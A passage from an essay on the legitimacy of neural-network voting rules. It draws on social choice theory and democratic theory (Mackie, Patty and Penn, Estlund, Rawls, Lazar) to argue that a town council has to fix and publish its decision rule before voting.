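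However, only 73.62% of the 22,309 online polls that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner. One possible reason is that many of the polls had few voters. Mackie notes that cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows, unless all rankings are equally likely. Small polls also produce more ties. Many learned systems serve small groups, so the online polls may be a better guide to them than public elections are.

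Different rules can also disagree when there is a Condorcet winner, as the example shows. Agreement may be weaker still when voters choose a committee. Caiata and colleagues cite research in which some committee rules chose very different winners, with both simulated and real preferences. When a cycle occurs, Mackie suggests falling back on a rule such as Borda or plurality. Patty and Penn object that those two rules may pick different winners, so choosing between them means choosing the outcome.

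Mackie's evidence weakens the case for learned rules in ordinary elections. The main comparison in *Learning How to Vote with Principles* used profiles in which all rankings were equally likely, the assumption that makes cycles most common. If nearly every real election has a Condorcet winner, a familiar rule that always elects that candidate will settle nearly all of them, leaving little for a network to improve.

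But Mackie's reassurance concerns how often a few familiar rules disagree when nobody has chosen among them for their results. It doesn't cover a rule that someone can tune after seeing the ballots. When A has 60 supporters, majority voting, the sum and the Nash function all choose A, yet an official who wants B needs only one defensible rule that selects it, such as the Borda count. An official who can train a new network has many more rules to try.

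### Giving reasons for a choice

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), Patty and Penn accept that preferences and principles often conflict in ways that no aggregation rule can resolve. They conclude that a government owes people an explanation of its trade-offs. According to Nou's review, *The Possible Dream*, they regard a decision as legitimate if its justification refers to the available alternatives and to the principle that guided the choice. Each step must be consistent with that principle, and the justification must explain why some alternatives were left out.

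Suppose the principle is that the majority decides between any two plans. The council can then justify A, because majorities prefer it to both B and C, but it can't justify C, which loses to both. If the preferences instead formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the council could start from B, move to A because a majority prefers it, and leave out C because a majority prefers B to C. This does justify A, but a council that chose B or C could give an equally good explanation. Patty and Penn prove that some choice always has an explanation of the kind they require, though not every choice does.

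*Social Choice and Legitimacy* takes the principle as given and states that it offers no guidance on which one to adopt. A council that adopted the Nash function could justify B as thoroughly as the council above justified A.

This gap matters more when a rule is easy to change, because any decision is optimal under some objective and a designer who picks the principle last can always supply a justification. American administrative law addresses a similar problem through the Chenery principle, which requires government agencies to rely on the reasons they gave when they acted. Nou considers this principle a good fit with the theory. Rational basis review, the courts' most lenient test for statutes, requires only a hypothetical reason. Saying that a result is optimal for some objective gives a reason of this weaker kind.

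Groups also find it harder than individuals to give reasons for their decisions. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that it may be logically impossible to match a group's reasons to its decisions. Suppose three councillors will fund a bridge only if it is both needed and affordable. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is needed but too expensive, and one thinks it is affordable but unnecessary. A majority thinks the bridge is needed and a majority thinks it is affordable, yet two of the three vote against it. The council must decide whether to vote on the reasons or on the bridge. A network trained only on past decisions would copy the council's decisions without learning which procedure produced them.

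### What gives a decision its standing

Theories of democracy differ over whether its authority comes from its results or from values in the method itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy organises the debate around this division. On the view of instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson, who look to the results, the 45 should accept A if the council's rule makes better decisions over time than the available alternatives.

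Optimisation scores every output against an objective, which seems to suit this view, but a high score means good results only if the objective is right. The two groups disagree about which objective is right. A gives the higher total utility, while B is better for the worst-off. An instrumentalist should therefore ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the objective, such as how many residents use the site five years later, and be ready to replace the rule if it does badly.

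Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano emphasise fair procedure because people disagree about justice and still need common decisions. Waldron argues that majority voting respects people by giving each person's view the most weight it can have while everyone's view counts equally. Christiano requires equality to be public, meaning that citizens can see that their institutions treat them as equals. The 45 can then have reason to accept A even if they remain sure B is better.

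Majority voting and the Borda count both treat all voters alike, so equal treatment of ballots can't decide between them. People also need an equal say over who chooses the rule. That can lead to a regress of rules for choosing rules, but an accepted charter can stop it. If a software company sets the loss weights and a town's residents can't change them, equal treatment inside the network doesn't make up for the residents' lack of say.

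Estlund combines the two approaches. Estlund argues that fairness alone can't explain authority, since a coin toss between A and B would also be fair. Under Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, a decision binds people because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, judged by standards acceptable to all reasonable points of view. The decision can bind people even when it is wrong, as a jury's verdict can.

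Estlund also denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. So a network could outperform every council in the country and still have no authority over the town. It could have authority only if residents with very different outlooks could accept the evidence that it is reliable. The political theorist Williams objects that reasonable citizens should not be confident that even democratic decisions reveal what promotes justice. They have even less reason to be confident in a new rule that has been right only in simulations.

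John Rawls holds that the use of political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. The vote on the site needs only to comply with such a constitution, but the rule for electing a parliament would be part of it. The justification for that rule would therefore have to make sense to people with different religions and philosophies. Showing that the rule has the lowest loss would persuade only people who already accept the loss function.

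*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) applies similar ideas to computer systems. Lazar holds that people who exercise power must have good ends, keep to proper limits and procedures (legitimacy), and have the right to exercise that power (authority), which comes from the community's authorisation. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards.

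In one of Lazar's examples, a town secretly uses a computer to appoint 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can prove their status, so their orders give nobody a reason to obey. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary observers can't tell. Lazar's position is more convincing for learned rules, since a town that can't examine its rule also can't notice when someone changes it.

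### What the council would have to do

Each of these accounts gives the council a reason to state its objective before it sees any results. An instrumentalist can judge a rule's performance only if the rule is fixed. On a procedural account, whoever picks the objective after the ballots are in has more say than everyone else. For Estlund, reliability belongs to a particular procedure, and a procedure altered for the occasion has no record of reliability. Lazar requires rules that people can know in advance.

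Before it collects ballots, the council should therefore publish the options, the rating scale, the loss and its weights, and the method for turning scores into a winner. If it uses a neural network, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the trained weights, so that anyone can check later that it used the same network.

Fixing the rule early doesn't help much if everyone already knows the town is split 55–45, so it would be better to adopt one rule for several years of votes on different questions.

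Residents also need reasons they can follow. Lazar wants explanations to show whether a different optimisation rule or performance measure would have produced quite different results. In the example, the council could say that A wins by majority vote and by total ratings, that B wins by the Borda count and the Nash function, and that the council uses majority voting because the town's charter requires it. Residents can understand that and object to it without studying the code. Lazar thinks the explanation is owed mainly to the whole community. It can often cover the system rather than every decision.

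A resident should be able to appeal over a misrecorded ballot, a departure from the published rule or a breach of a guaranteed minimum, but not merely because they lost the vote. In some cases, residents must also be able to challenge the rule itself. Lazar describes Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people notices for supposed welfare debts. The system averaged their incomes, which it should not have done, so the fault lay in the rule rather than in individual files. If the council finds a fault in its own rule, it can correct the breach at once, but it should apply any change of objective only to later votes, so that an appeal doesn't become another chance to pick the winner.

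Finally, some public body has to answer for the choice. Lazar observes that American courts use a program made by the company Northpointe in decisions about pre-trial detention, and that the company's head could affect dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Online platforms have a similar power over copyright. Governments shield them from liability if they promptly remove pirated material, so the platforms remove too much and in effect rewrite the law without authorisation.

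A software company can advise the town on loss weights, but the council should adopt them by a recorded vote and be able to change them. Even Riker's modest case for elections depends on this, because if the council doesn't control the weights, replacing the councillors won't change how the town makes decisions.

### An opaque rule that breaks fewer axioms

A network might still do better than any rule the council can explain. The best network in *Learning How to Vote with Principles* had only a tiny lead over Stable Voting, but suppose a future one broke each axiom on the council's list half as often as any named rule, and nobody could say why it picked a particular winner. Hornischer and Terzopoulou call this a dilemma, because voting systems should be transparent, while neural networks might discover better rules but are notoriously opaque.

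Supporters of the network can point out that breaking an axiom often harms someone. If the town elects a committee, for example, a group large enough to deserve two seats may get only one. Rejecting the network would leave such groups underrepresented because other people want to understand the count. Many voters already use systems whose results they couldn't calculate themselves, such as the single transferable vote, and rely on others to check the result. If the council publishes the network and the anonymised ballots, anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation.

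Repeating the calculation confirms that the network chose A, but it doesn't explain why A should win. Lazar imagines a person who makes every decision by horoscope and does very well by luck. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands the reasons for them. The comparison isn't exact, because the network's success wouldn't be luck, but the residents would still be following advice without being able to examine or endorse the reasons for it.

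The list of axioms is also disputable. Mackie cites experiments by Davies and colleagues in which almost all participants rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives in concrete cases. If a network's lead came mostly from satisfying that axiom, the network would have improved on a property that few people want.

Opacity could also give some voters an advantage. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* describes work by Holliday and colleagues, who trained networks to manipulate elections with up to six options and 21 voters. Large enough networks learned to manipulate every voting rule in the study to a voter's advantage, given only which option would win each head-to-head contest, though some rules were harder to manipulate than others. A campaign with money and engineers could try the same against the town's network, and other residents would have trouble noticing.

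Part of the dilemma goes away if the network only proposes a winner and the council has to justify the choice separately. Caiata and colleagues use only axioms that anyone can check from one set of ballots and its result. The council could publish the results of these checks for the proposed winner and its closest rivals. In the example, A passes the tests for a majority's first choice and for a Condorcet winner, and B fails both. Supporters of B can reply that none of the tests protects the worst-off, and that A would fail one that did. Residents can argue about which tests to include without knowing anything about the network.

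This check can't cover anonymity, neutrality or independence, because testing any of them requires comparing results across different profiles. The architecture would have to guarantee anonymity and neutrality, and the council would have to disclose how often the network violates independence.

For a binding public vote, a named rule is easier to justify than a network. Public elections rarely produce the cycles that a network might handle better, and the learned committee rules that Caiata and colleagues tested did worse than Borda on real ballots. A network is easier to justify when the town must choose among thousands of combinations of projects and simple rules do badly. Even then, the council should reject any proposal it can't defend with a published check.

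### Approval and legitimacy

People's approval of a learned rule is easier to measure than its legitimacy. The players in Koster and colleagues' investment game and the people who helped build the food charity's algorithm mostly approved of what they got, but neither result shows whether people would feel bound by a decision they opposed.

To measure that, researchers could tell randomly assigned groups that the same decision came from a majority vote, a Borda count or an opaque network, then compare how many opponents of the decision in each group were willing to comply. The comparison would help a council predict resistance. High compliance still wouldn't establish legitimacy, because people may accept a decision out of habit or because they were misled. They may also reject a fair decision just because they lost.

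Lazar makes a related distinction between understanding a decision and merely feeling that one does. A company could test twenty explanations, publish the one that gets the most approval and leave the rule unchanged. On Lazar's account, people may be treated as equals even if they wrongly believe they are being treated as inferiors, but not if they have no way to find out whether they are. Legitimacy therefore depends partly on what people could discover about how they are treated.

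Suppose the 45 accept plan A because the council says it chose the voting rule before the vote. They then learn that the council ran the Borda count first, saw B win and switched to majority voting. The ballots and the winning plan haven't changed, but the 45 have lost their reason for accepting the result.
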